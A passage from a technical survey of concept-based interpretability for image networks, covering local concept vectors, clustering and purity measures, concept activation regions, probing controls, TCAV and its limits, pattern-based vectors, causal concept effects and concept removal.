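| ViT | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| SWIN | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

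The scores for local vectors aren't comparable with the rest, because each vector is scored on the image used to fit it. The cluster averages also have an advantage over Net2Vec, because each concept has several averages to match to an image but only one Net2Vec vector. Even so, Net2Vec did clearly better in the last layers of the three networks with transformers (0.54 against 0.44 in SWIN, for example), so Mikriukov and colleagues are too generous there in describing the cluster averages as consistently comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better.

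The average of all local vectors did worse than Net2Vec in every layer compared, as the cat example suggests. The most extreme case was "person" in SWIN. In the deeper of the two layers tested, local vectors had a mean IoU of 0.54 on their own images, while their average had an IoU of 0.01.

For animals in EfficientNet's last layer, Net2Vec reached an IoU of 0.64, while the local vectors reached only 0.58. In principle, the best vector for an image should outline the concept in that image at least as well as any other vector, so either the fitting found poor weights or minimizing the loss does not maximize IoU. Either way, some of the scatter among local vectors comes from the method, not the network.

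### Looking for sub-concepts

Mikriukov and colleagues look for groups of vectors in two ways. The first, Ward linkage, starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their cluster averages. This produces a tree, which can be cut at some height to give a set of clusters.

The second way uses UMAP, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data, to place the vectors on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together where possible. A Gaussian mixture model then describes the map as a set of overlapping oval clouds. The researchers choose the number of clouds using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit but penalises extra clouds.

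A flat map has to distort the data. In a space with 256 dimensions, as many as 257 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat map only three can, so some points will look closer together than they are. UMAP also scales distances according to how crowded each neighbourhood is, so a dense cluster and a sparse one can look equally compact. The size of a cloud and the gap between two clouds are therefore weak evidence about the latent space. Ward linkage is a useful check because it works on the original vectors. In this study the two approaches broadly agreed, which makes it less likely that the groups are artefacts of the map. The agreement can't rule out effects of the fitting or of the backgrounds, because both approaches start from the same vectors.

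The clearest sub-concepts were of "car". In both detectors, the local vectors formed separate clusters for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the nearby and mid-distance clusters. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet photographs, which usually focus on one object, gave little need to recognise distant cars, and that the classifiers' deeper layers have grids too coarse to show such cars in detail.

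This evidence is suggestive but informal, because the researchers chose by hand where to cut each tree and named the clusters after looking at the images. Distance also affects the fitting, since a distant car may cover less than one grid position, where its activations mix with those of the road. The influence of surroundings is even plainer in the sub-concepts of "person", which included tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. A cluster of surfers could reflect the sea as much as the surfers.

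### Measuring overlap between concepts

To measure confusion, Mikriukov and colleagues cluster the vectors of several concepts together and compute purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster:

Purity = (1/*n*) Σ (number of vectors of the most common concept in each cluster)

Suppose ten vectors form three clusters. The first contains four cars and a truck, the second a car and two trucks, and the third two buses. The most common concept in each cluster accounts for 4, 2 and 2 vectors respectively, so the purity is 8/10. A single cluster of all ten would have a purity of 5/10, and ten clusters of one vector each would have a purity of 1. Purity therefore tends to rise with the number of clusters, so it makes sense to compare it only between clusterings with similar numbers of clusters.

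The researchers choose clusters by working down the Ward tree. They keep a branch if more than 80% of it belongs to one concept or if it is smaller than a minimum size, set at 5% of the samples. Otherwise they split it. This gave an average of 17 to 21 clusters on MS COCO, regardless of the network or layer. The number evidently depends heavily on the stopping rule, so it is a poor measure of how many sub-concepts a network has.

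Purity on MS COCO ranged from 0.22 in DETR's last encoder layer to 0.61 in SWIN's last layer, and on Pascal VOC from 0.25 to 0.72. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the higher scores on Pascal VOC to its simpler scenes and annotations, but it also produced 24 to 28 clusters, which would raise purity somewhat anyway.

In the classifiers, purity was highest in the last layer. In DETR, it fell from 0.48 in the second encoder layer to 0.22 in the sixth, even though Net2Vec's mean IoU rose from 0.56 to 0.59. A layer can therefore be good for outlining concepts but poor for telling them apart, which is another reason not to treat a high IoU as evidence that a concept has a distinct place in latent space.

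The second measure, separation, is the smallest distance between a vector of one concept and a vector of another, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set. If cars lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and trucks at 5, 7 and 10, the smallest distance between a car and a truck is 3 and the largest distance overall is 10, so the separation is 0.3. One extra truck at 2.1 would reduce it to 0.01. Separation is therefore very sensitive to a single mislabelled image, and it also tends to fall as the number of images grows.

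To compare one concept with all the others, Mikriukov and colleagues divide the smallest gap by the average distance within the concept. Across the six networks, this ratio ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 for trucks, 0.05 to 0.14 for cars and 0.07 to 0.15 for buses, but from 0.36 to 0.78 for zebras. Buses were also close to trains, and cats to dogs.

The researchers found two causes for clusters that mixed cars, trucks and buses. First, some regions carried more than one label, so the same vehicle appeared both as a car and as a truck. Two nearly identical masks on the same image produce nearly identical vectors in any network, so this confusion comes from the dataset. Second, the label "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, which don't look much alike. Splitting it into these three might help.

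Concepts can also overlap because they appear in similar surroundings. In EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, boats had low separation from elephants, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to the watery scenes they share. This overlap doesn't show that the networks have trouble telling a boat from an elephant. An engineer who finds two overlapping concepts should therefore look at the images and check the network's predictions before concluding that the network confuses them.

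### Finding similar and unusual images

Local vectors that are close together should come from images of similar objects in similar settings. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this by using each of the 3,212 vectors to search among the others. They scored the results with mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when vectors of the same concept rank near the top. For the five nearest vectors, the score was 0.73 in DETR's second encoder layer, 0.70 in SWIN's last layer and 0.40 in MobileNetV3's last layer. DETR's last encoder layer scored 0.39, in line with its low purity.

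A result is scored as correct if it shows the right concept, whatever the setting, so the evidence that the search also matches settings comes from examples. A search for a cat beside a monitor returned other cats beside monitors or laptops, and a search for a capybara with a person in the background returned more capybaras with people. The match was sometimes looser than a person would expect. A search for people playing baseball also returned people skiing, so the vector may have captured "doing sport" more than "in a stadium".

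The same distances can reveal outliers. For each vector, Mikriukov and colleagues add up its distances to all other vectors of the same concept, then inspect the images with the largest totals. The outliers included a capybara mask that traced only the animal's outline, a close-up of only a person's hand, blurred pictures of cats, and scenes with a similar animal next to the target. Broken masks are the most straightforward finding, because an engineer can confirm them by eye and fix them. The researchers expect networks to make more mistakes on the other outliers, but leave testing this to future work.

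### Replacing the plane with a curved boundary

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) address the limits of a single vector differently, by keeping one classifier per concept but letting its boundary curve. They work with whole images and begin with an example of how a flat boundary can fail.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its final layer computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, so the classes must be separable by planes in latent space. Striped animals don't have to be separable from plain ones in this way. For example, if the latent space has two dimensions, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), the four classes are easy to separate, but no straight line puts both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. If *w·a + b* were positive for tigers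 and zebras, adding the two sums would give 2*b* > 0, because the positions cancel out. If it were also negative for lions and cows, the same step would give 2*b* < 0, which is a contradiction.

The example shows that a good classifier can fail to make a concept linearly readable, but not that this is common. In three or more dimensions, a plane can split four tight groups in any way unless all four lie in a common plane.

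Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the weighted sum with a measure of closeness, called a kernel. Their usual choice is κ(*h*, *h′*) = exp(−γ²|*h* − *h′*|²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. They define the density of a concept at a point *h* as

ρ(*h*) = (mean closeness to positive examples) − (mean closeness to negative examples)

With γ = 1 and one example of each animal, the density ρ is 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. The simplest concept activation region contains every point where ρ is positive, so here it is made up of separate areas around the tiger and the zebra. To save computation, the researchers usually draw the boundary with a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but can leave out many of the examples.

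They tested this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. Curved boundaries classified new examples substantially better than planes, especially in late layers. These layers have fewer dimensions than early ones, which makes it harder to separate the examples with a plane. In the bird network's second-to-last layer, curved boundaries had an average accuracy of 93%. With this kernel, the regions depend only on distances between activations, so rotating the latent space leaves them unchanged.

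A more flexible classifier is a less strict test of the network, because it can do more of the recognising itself. In one comparison on digits, another kernel fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse than the usual one on new examples. Testing on new examples can detect this overfitting, but not whether the classifier has learned the concept from information the network merely passes along. The rise in accuracy with depth is better evidence that the network contributes something, though comparisons with raw input and an untrained network matter even more for a flexible classifier than for a plane.

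A region also has no single direction to compare with those of other concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using the density's slope at each point as a local concept vector. This vector depends on where an image lies relative to all the examples, whereas a LoCE depends on the contrast between an object and its background.

The link between a concept and a class can also be scored by the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. This score's correlation with the share that people labelled as showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For TCAV, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to a concept, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But the region score doesn't use the network's output, so it can be high for a concept that a class always shows and the network ignores. A closer match with human labels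 therefore doesn't make it a better measure of what the network uses.

Mikriukov and colleagues object that regions, like planes, still require strict separation. The objection holds for a single concept, since no boundary can correctly sort two identical pickups with opposite labels. It is less convincing for confusion between concepts, because each concept gets its own region and regions can overlap. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure this overlap by dividing the number of images inside both regions by the number inside at least one.

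Their medical example suggests that a plane is sometimes enough. They trained a network on data from 171,942 men to predict death from prostate cancer, then looked for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. With a linear kernel, the classifiers reached accuracies of 90% to 100%. This is less surprising because the network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade. Still, it makes sense to try a plane first and use a curved boundary only if it does clearly better on new examples.

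## Whether the network uses a concept it encodes

Even a boundary that sorts new examples perfectly doesn't show that the network's output depends on the concept. For example, a network could encode information about wheels but recognise bicycles by their frames alone.

### Readable but unused

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from research on language models, where these classifiers are called probes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. They then trained probes to read each property from the network's representation of new sentences, and compared the results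 with those for networks trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one type of network. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, new word vectors | Property held constant, new word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
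| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference to accuracy. Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell but stayed above 50%, and it was again about the same whether or not the networks had a use for the property. Similarly, when an image classifier starts from ImageNet weights and then learns a new task, a concept vector may find information left over from the earlier training.

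Networks can even encode noise. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though by less in smaller networks.

These experiments show that the training task didn't require the property, so being able to read a property from a network doesn't establish that it is useful for the task. The trained networks may still be sensitive to the property, though, because a network that has only seen the past tense may well respond differently to the present tense.

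A probe can also do well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only memorise the tags. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

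A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost no accuracy on parts of speech but greatly increased memorisation. Reducing it to 10 units cut accuracy on the control task to 80.6%, while accuracy on parts of speech barely changed, at 97.2%.

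Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

An engineer could adapt the idea to images. To check a vector for "striped animal", they would label randomly chosen species as positive and fit a second vector to those labels. If the second vector sorts new photographs equally well, the first may be accurate because it detects individual species, such as tigers and zebras, rather than stripes. Labelling each image at random would be a poor control, because no classifier can predict such labels for new images, so the control accuracy would always be close to chance.

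Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unlike language and possibly trivial, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even when it does, selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues' probes found properties that the network's task didn't need, and memorising words can't explain this result because the relevant words in the training and test sets were kept separate.

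### Measuring sensitivity with TCAV

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) also uses the network's output. Kim and colleagues start with a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

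A CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position, unlike a Net2Vec vector. For the last block of ResNet-50, that is 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 weights. With so many weights and only a few dozen images, some plane will almost always separate the two sets, whatever they show, so even a random set of images yields a vector.

The next step is to shift an image's activations *a* slightly along the CAV *v* and see how the score for a class changes. The score *hₖ* is the network's raw output for class *k*, before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. The rate of change is the directional derivative:

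*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [ *hₖ*(*a* + ε*v*) − *hₖ*(*a*) ] / ε = ∇*hₖ*(*a*) · *v*

If it is positive for a photograph of a zebra and the concept "striped", a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of images of class *k* with *S* > 0) / (number of images of class *k*)

A score near 1 means that the concept's direction almost always favours the class, and a score near 0 means that it almost always counts against the class.

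To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

Related concepts often have similar vectors, so Kim and colleagues also train relative CAVs, which use related concepts instead of random images as the negative examples. For "striped", these could be dotted and meshed textures. The derivative then measures whether the class score rises as the activations become more like those for stripes and less like those for the other textures. Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on gender and on a medical classifier.

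"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" checked the method on networks whose behaviour was partly known. Four networks were trained on photographs of cabs, zebras and cucumbers with captions such as "cab" written on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. The more accuracy a network kept on photographs without captions, the more it must have relied on the picture rather than the caption. Every network relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers it varied. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed the same pattern. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

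This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The "picture" vector for cabs came from photographs of cabs, so it was close to a vector for the class itself. The experiment also had only two candidate explanations, and the captions were easy to tell apart from the rest of the image.

### What the TCAV score leaves out

The score counts only the signs of the derivatives. Suppose five photographs of zebras give these (invented) derivatives for two concepts:

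| Concept | Derivatives | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 4, 4, 4, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.36 |

"Striped" has a perfect TCAV score but hardly any effect, much less than "grass", whose score is unremarkable. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV uses the signs of the derivatives because their scale isn't known in advance. Kim and colleagues mention the size of the derivatives as an alternative. Reporting both the score and the size would take little extra computation, since the method already computes the derivatives.

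Statistical significance doesn't fill this gap. With 500 runs, a mean score of 0.56 differs significantly from 0.5 however widely the individual scores vary.

Another weakness of the test is that it uses the same concept images in every run and changes only the random images. If someone picked 30 unrelated photographs and called them a concept, all 500 vectors would reflect whatever those photographs happen to have in common, and the scores could fall consistently on one side of 0.5. *Best of both worlds* describes the test as a comparison between two groups of scores. This comparison is stricter if the second group comes from vectors learned with random images in place of the concept images, because the engineer can then see how far from 0.5 the scores for a meaningless concept tend to fall.

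If only a weighted sum lies between a layer and the output, the derivative is the same for every image. Either all the images count towards the score or none do, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A score of 1 from such a layer shows only that this one derivative is positive, no matter how many images were tested.

A derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change in the activations. If stripes have already raised the zebra score as far as they can, the derivative may be close to zero even though removing the stripes would lower the score considerably. Because TCAV uses only the raw score of one class, it can't distinguish a concept that favours zebras from one that raises the scores of all classes equally and leaves every prediction unchanged.

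### Why the best reader can point the wrong way

All of this assumes that the CAV points in the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. It may not. Suppose one filter responds to wheels and to asphalt, and another to asphalt alone. Call the wheel signal *s* and the asphalt signal *d*, for disturbance:

*x₁* = *s* + *d*,  *x₂* = *d*

The best way to read *s* is to subtract the second filter's activation from the first's, because *x₁* − *x₂* = *s*. A good linear classifier will therefore have weights proportional to (1, −1), where the −1 cancels the asphalt's contribution to *x₁*. But adding a wheel to a photograph raises *x₁* without changing *x₂*, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). The cat vectors subtracted the sofa-cushion filter for the same reason that this classifier subtracts *x₂*.

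The table compares the derivatives of three possible outputs along the two directions. (Scaling the first vector to length 1 would change the numbers but not the signs.)

| Output | What it depends on | Derivative along (1, −1) | Derivative along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₂* | *d* | −1 | 0 |
| *x₁* + *x₂* | *s* + 2*d* | 0 | 1 |
| *x₁* − *x₂* | *s* | 2 | 1 |

The first output does not depend on wheels, yet its derivative along the classifier's weights is −1 for every image. TCAV would give it a score of 0 in every run, the result would pass the significance test, and the engineer would conclude that wheels count against the class. TCAV would show no sensitivity to wheels for the second output, even though that output depends on them. More data wouldn't fix either error, since the classifier already detects wheels perfectly.

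Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a remedy that they take from research on brain imaging. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations. They reverse this and predict the activations from the label. If *t* is the label, their pattern-based CAV is

*h* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

For a concept that is either present or absent, this equals the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. If asphalt is equally common in both groups, *d* averages out and the result is (1, 0). *From Hope to Safety* (2023) uses the same covariance for the same reason, but doesn't divide it by the variance.

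The difference of means is also less sensitive to scale than logistic regression. Doubling one filter's activations and halving the weights that the next layer gives it doesn't change what the network computes. The difference of means doubles for that filter while the gradient halves, so the filter's contribution to the derivative stays the same. With an unpenalised logistic regression, the filter's weight halves along with the gradient, so its contribution falls to a quarter, and the total can even change sign. Normalising the activations before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people seldom do it.

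To test their vectors, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands and swapping parts of cartoon birds. The difference in activations within a pair shows the direction in which the concept actually shifts them. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity to this direction than vectors from a support vector machine, the usual choice for CAVs. The support vector machine, which is trained to separate images with the concept from images without it, was better at telling them apart, so Pahde and colleagues recommend ordinary classifiers for detecting a concept.

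They also tested the effect on TCAV. Each of their ten classes of cartoon bird had one defining part, such as wings of a particular shape and colour, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern-based vectors reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet, while the ordinary vectors scored lower.

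In ResNet18, every vector reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues attributed this to the network's coarse localisation of the concepts. But only averaging and a weighted sum follow ResNet18's last block, so if they took the activations from the end of that block, every possible vector would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1 and reach the maximum automatically. The measure also treats scores of 0 and 1 as equal, although a defining part should count in favour of its class. The networks had to use every concept in this experiment, so it shows that the new vectors miss fewer used concepts but doesn't test whether they raise fewer false alarms. The evidence on false alarms is a two-dimensional example much like the one above.

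Pahde and colleagues ran a more practical test, using the vectors to repair networks. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photographs in the training data, so that networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared derivative along the timestamp vector, which suppresses the wrong feature if the vector is misdirected. With timestamps on all test images, VGG16's accuracy was 0.28 before the repair, at most 0.37 after a repair with an ordinary vector, and 0.69 after a repair with the pattern-based one. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

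The pattern-based vector didn't always do better. For ResNet18 and the brightened X-rays, it reached 0.67, while one of the ordinary vectors reached 0.74. For EfficientNet, accuracy on skin photographs with real sticking plasters stayed at 0.82 with the ordinary vectors but fell to 0.79 with the pattern-based one.

Averaging removes a disturbance only if it is unrelated to the concept. Suppose photographs with wheels also show more asphalt, so that *d* is on average 1 higher in them, and the wheel signal is 1 when wheels are present. The difference of means is then (2, 1). The derivative of the output *x₂* along it is 1, so the output appears to increase with the presence of wheels even though it does not depend on the wheel signal. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. Pairs of edited images solve the problem where someone can make them, because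 both images in a pair contain the same asphalt.

### Changing the concept in the image

If the engineer can edit wheels out of a photograph, there is a more direct test, which is to see whether the output changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept *C* on the output *f* as

CaCE = E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1) ] − E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0) ]

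*I* is the image, and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing photographs with and without wheels, because those photographs also differ in whatever tends to accompany wheels.

TCAV can give a high score to a concept the network doesn't use. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, where each bar was red or green. When the colours were balanced, the network ignored them, and both CaCE and TCAV gave colour no importance. Then they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction. CaCE for colour was therefore still zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

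Goyal and colleagues think the correlation probably distorted the TCAV score. If the examples of "red" came from the same data, about nine in ten were horizontal, so the colour vector would also have encoded orientation, just as the wheel vector encoded asphalt. Counting only signs may also have inflated the score, because a sensitivity to colour far too small to change any prediction is enough for a score of 1.0.

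Outside such artificial settings, editing the images is difficult. Measuring how "male" affects the class "doctor" would require replacing every man in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to produce such image pairs, but it learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so if bicycles usually appear near cars, it may add a car along with a bicycle. They don't claim that their method removes confounding completely.

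Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out to an average of zero, so it makes sense to look at individual pairs. The result also depends on the method of editing. If the wheels are erased from an image of a bicycle, a network may respond to the oddness of the image rather than to the missing wheels. Some concepts can't change alone, for instance when they exclude one another.

CaCE doesn't involve a concept vector or a particular layer, so it can show that the network uses wheels without showing that the engineer's vector is involved.

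### Removing the concept from the activations

Another approach is to remove the concept from a layer's activations, leaving the image unchanged. If the output gets worse, the later layers presumably used the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then projected the activations onto the space perpendicular to the probe's weights so that it could no longer detect the property. A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so they repeated the procedure until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

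Removing anything from a representation may damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
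| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse parts of speech are the clearest case of a property that BERT seems to use, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The same comparison is nearly uninformative for grammatical relations, because removing them means removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves almost nothing whichever directions are chosen.

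Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did not harm the network's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that removal will do damage.

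Removing a concept from the last layer tests only whether later computation uses it, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it is during most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

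A more basic problem is that the probe's direction may reflect other features besides the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest examples. If another feature helps classify those closest examples, the classifier will use it too.

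Suppose a layer has one filter for bicycle frames and one for wheels, and the bicycle output depends only on the first. The wheel filter separates the following (invented) examples perfectly, with a margin of 1. But weights of (1, 1) have a margin of 1.41, so a maximum-margin classifier chooses them. Removing that direction has this effect:

| Image | (Frame, wheel) before | Wheel? | (Frame, wheel) after | Bicycle output before | Bicycle output after |
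|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (1, 1) | yes | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Empty road | (−1, −1) | no | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Car wheel, close up | (−1, 3) | yes | (−2, 2) | −1 | −2 |
| Frame without wheels | (1, −3) | no | (2, −2) | 1 | 2 |
| Bicycle, close up | (1, 3) | yes | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The output no longer distinguishes a bicycle from an empty road, and it is wrong for the close-up of a bicycle. An engineer who saw these errors would wrongly conclude that the network had been using wheels.

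In another control, Elazar and colleagues give the correct labels back after the removal and retrain the last step. If performance recovers, they take this as evidence that losing the property can account for the damage. Here that recovery would be misleading. Bicycles usually have wheels, so the wheel label can stand in for the lost frame information. If the label is 1 for yes and −1 for no, adding it to 0.75 times the damaged frame value classifies all five images correctly. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a removal can pass this control even if it also removed unrelated properties.

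In experiments on three text datasets and a synthetic one, Kumar and colleagues found that as the correlation between the main task and the concept grew, the removal method destroyed more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that didn't use the concept, removal made it either use the concept or become less accurate, regardless of the correlation. Repeating the projection doesn't restore what the first one wrongly removed, and enough repetitions can erase everything in the representation.

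A drop in accuracy after a concept's directions are removed is weak evidence that the network uses the concept when the concept is correlated with the task, which is when engineers tend to worry about it. The absence of a drop is easier to interpret, as it suggests that the later layers didn't depend on the removed directions for the images tested, though they might still use a form of the concept that a linear probe can't find.

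Besides removal, researchers can intervene on activations by patching, which means copying an activation vector from one run of the network into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on language models to predict which patches will succeed. Vectors from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One of the paper's controls rules this out by shuffling the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because the labels record the results of interventions, they tie the probes more closely to the network's behaviour than labels supplied by a person would.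 But accurate predictions don't establish that the direction a probe found causes the patches to succeed.

### Decodable, sensitive or causally used

The engineer can call "wheel" decodable if a restricted classifier finds it in new photographs and clearly outperforms suitable controls.

A TCAV result is evidence that the bicycle score is sensitive to a particular vector at a particular layer. This means the score is sensitive to wheels only if the vector also points in the direction that wheels move the activations. The engineer can check this with even a few edited pairs. The report should include the size of the derivatives alongside the TCAV score.

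Showing that the network uses wheels requires an intervention that changes wheels and little else, and the most direct option is to edit the image. To test whether the concept vector is part of the explanation, the engineer could erase the wheels from a photograph and then restore only the part of the lost activation that lies along the vector. If the bicycle score recovers, and adding an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the later layers can use the information the vector carries. If the score doesn't recover, the network may still use wheels, but this vector doesn't capture how.

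## Finding biases between target classes

An engineer can use concept vectors to look for three possible signs of bias: two concepts have unexpectedly similar vectors, a class score is sensitive to a concept that shouldn't matter, or a vector works worse on some instances of its concept than on others. Each can also have a harmless explanation. If the vectors for "wheelchair" and "bicycle" are similar, for example, the network may be confusing the two, or the similarity may come from their spoked wheels or from example photographs that show both on pavements.

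### Similar vectors

Fong and Vedaldi found the nearest neighbours of several concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, once with vectors trained on masks and once with vectors trained on whole images. The table lists the five closest concepts and their cosine similarities.

| Concept | Trained on masks | Trained on whole images |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
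| House | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56, bandstand 0.54, watchtower 0.52 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54, chimney 0.53, earth 0.52 |
| Wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54, wheelchair 0.53, water wheel 0.48 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52, road 0.51, license plate 0.49 |

Vectors trained on masks are mostly close to those of similar objects, while vectors trained on whole images are often close to those of parts and surroundings. The labels explain much of this difference. With whole images, a photograph is a positive example of "headlight" if it shows one anywhere, and most photographs with headlights also show wheels, so the classifiers for "headlight" and "wheel" share many positive examples. Two concepts that appear in exactly the same photographs have identical labels, so the same training gives them the same vector in any network, even an untrained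 one. "Bedroom" and "headboard", whose vectors have a similarity of 0.90, probably appear in nearly the same photographs.

When a concept is learned from masks, a headlight next to a wheel is a negative example of "wheel", so a wheel vector that responds to headlights does worse. When two objects appear together, this therefore tends to make their vectors less similar, and the vectors end up similar mainly when the network responds to the two objects in similar ways.

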